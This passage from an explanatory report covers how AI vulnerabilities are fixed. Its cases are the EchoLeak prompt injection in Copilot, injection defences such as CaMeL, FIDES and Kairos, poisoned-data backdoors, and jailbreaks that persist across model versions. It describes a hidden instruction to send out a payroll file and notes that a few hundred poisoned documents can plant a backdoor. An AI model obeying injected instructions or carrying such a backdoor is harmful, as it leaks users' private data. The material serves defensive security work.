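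GCVE (2025), a public database, lists two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no help from the user, and could obtain highly confidential data. But Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the component with the flaw, and that an attacker could alter some data. Under the CVSS formula, the first judgement alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6. That judgement is difficult to make about an AI assistant, because Copilot and the files it can open might count as one system or several.

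In November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, EPSS still estimated a chance of about 7% that someone would exploit the flaw within 30 days. That was higher than its estimates for 94% of the flaws it covers. The figure may make sense for software that thousands of companies have yet to update, but it is of little use for a service that Microsoft runs and has already fixed.

Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, told Goldman that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which he called "on the (very) high side". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the complete repair to May, which would make it about four months. Gruss said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. A company can prepare for some of that delay by deciding in advance who handles a prompt injection.

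Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing. Under a strict 60-day limit, it would have published in March, before Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw. Waiting seems to have been right, since the flaw was severe, Microsoft was working on it, and there was no sign that attackers knew about it.

The repair did not end this class of flaw. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes the attack as an extended version of one already found in a dozen products. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another flaw, from October 2025, that let Copilot disclose information and also had a score of 9.3. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers one from 2026. The public descriptions are too short to show whether these flaws had the same cause, so they are not evidence that the EchoLeak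 repair failed.

### Limiting what a prompt injection can do

Microsoft says it looks for variations of every flaw people report. It divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A classifier that scans for hidden instructions is probabilistic, while a rule that stops Copilot from opening certain files is deterministic because it works even if an attacker has completely misled the model. Microsoft advises other organisations to assume that prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit its effects.

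Developers can contain a known flaw by limiting the combination of things an assistant can do. Willison identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft. An assistant that reads private files and emails from strangers but cannot contact the outside world could not send those files to an attacker, though it might still mislead its user.

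Developers can also require the user to confirm an action before the AI takes it. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Confirmation works best when requests are rare and clear. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns of confirmation fatigue. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions may well approve the next without reading it.

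Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted text more thoroughly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. If a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team chat and send him the time of a meeting, the process runs like this:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
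2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns an address.
4. The software labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against the developer's policies, which might forbid messages to an address from an untrusted source.

If a stranger hid an instruction in the chat to send out the payroll file as well, it would have no effect, because the privileged model never reads the chat and the quarantined model cannot add a step to the program. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

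The stranger could still post a false address for Bob, and only the labels and policies would stop the message from going there. CaMeL is therefore only as secure as its policies. It also cannot stop a false statement in the chat from appearing in a summary. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring an agent to resolve or escalate a security alert before it finishes. Their extension checks the whole plan before any of it runs.

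CaMeL also makes some useful tasks difficult or impossible. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list. The agent cannot plan the work without reading the list, but someone else may have written part of it.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that it completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks, less than half the share their own system completed. The exact figures call for some caution because both teams were promoting their own systems and the SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL for their test, but both teams found a large loss of usefulness.

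Newer designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. FIDES, from Costa's team at Microsoft, hides untrusted data from the planning model only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. Some attacks succeeded when the policies were switched off, so the protection comes from the policies as well as from hiding the data.

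Hempel's system, Kairos, runs the agent in an isolated environment and holds back doubtful file changes and messages while the agent keeps working. A person or another language model later decides whether to release them, with more evidence of what they would do. On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. Under a stricter version, which refused anything its policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of those tasks.

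Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the isolated environment without approval, but not that every approval is correct. An attack success rate of 2.7% may be acceptable for an assistant that arranges files its owner can restore, but it would be much too high for an agent that makes bank payments based on emails from strangers. A bank would do better to use a strict design and have its staff do the tasks that design can't handle.

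### Removing poisoned data

A developer that discovers a backdoor in a hosted model can quickly block the phrase that triggers it. This may work well, because a backdoor usually depends on a particular phrase, while a jailbreak can take many forms. But the behaviour is still in the model, and other triggers may remain undiscovered.

Developers next need to find the poisoned documents. They need records of where each document came from and when they collected it, so that they can search for other material from the same source. Removing most of the poisoned documents may not be enough, because in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 created a backdoor, though 100 did not. If an attacker had planted 1,000, a developer who removed 750 of them would leave 250, which might still create the backdoor in a retrained model.

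Retraining from scratch on clean data is the most reliable repair, but also the most expensive. If the poisoned data was added late in training, the developer may be able to go back to a version saved before then and repeat only the last stage. Further training on clean text is cheaper, but in one of Souly's experiments it weakened the backdoor only slowly, and other backdoors have persisted through safety training. A developer who relies on further training should test the trigger phrase repeatedly before removing the filter that blocks it.

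### Repairing open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. But it can release a corrected version, warn companies that use the old one, offer them a classifier to add, and ask hosting sites to remove the flawed files. How much these steps help depends mainly on whether the people with copies want the fix.

A company whose customer service agent is vulnerable to prompt injection has good reason to install an update. If 10,000 companies use the model and 80% update within a month, 8,000 are safer, but 2,000 still have the flaw. Attackers can also learn of the flaw from the announcement and look for companies that have not updated. The developer can reduce this risk by warning the largest users privately first, although it may not know who they are.

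A person who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old version, so an update cannot solve that problem even if every legitimate user installs it. The developer can only make the next model less useful for attacks, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, and defenders have to prepare for what the old model can do.

Testing before release is therefore much more important for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix every copy afterward. If testers find a severe flaw that would still matter after somebody removed the model's refusals, the developer should delay the release or keep the weights private. A later fix would not protect anyone from people who had already downloaded the flawed model.

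### When a partial fix is enough

Blocking a single reported attack is a reasonable first response to almost any flaw in a hosted model. That can be enough if the attack does little harm and variations are hard to find, but not for a flaw like EchoLeak, where another route to the same data could be just as damaging.

A severe flaw usually justifies fixing the whole class of similar flaws, even if the product becomes less useful. If a stranger could otherwise obtain a company's payroll through an assistant, it is probably worth preventing the assistant from sending messages outside the company. Developers can sometimes reduce the inconvenience by applying the restriction only after the assistant has read something untrusted.

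For some flaws, the best decision is to accept the remaining risk. This is defensible if the possible harm is small or other controls limit it, and if a further fix would block too much legitimate work to justify the added protection. The developer should record why it accepted the risk and monitor for abuse. It should also reconsider whenever the product gains new abilities, because a flaw that could only spoil a summary becomes much more serious once the assistant can send money.

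### Waiting for the next model

Waiting can be reasonable when an immediate fix would do more harm than the flaw. On a service that handles 10 million requests a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks one more request in 1,000 would stop 10,000 harmless requests daily. If a jailbreak only gets a chatbot to swear, it makes sense for developers to leave it for six weeks and fix it when they train the next model.

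Waiting for the next model to fix a flaw is inadequate if attackers are using the flaw or it could cause serious harm. The developer should at least contain such a flaw in the meantime, which may mean switching off a feature. The next model may also arrive late, and customers may keep using the old one after the new one is released.

The next model may have the same flaw. A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, and 11 older jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5. If the new model is more capable, the flaw could do more damage. A developer that waits for the next model to fix a flaw should therefore add the reported attack and its variations to that model's tests, and hold back the release if a serious attack still works.
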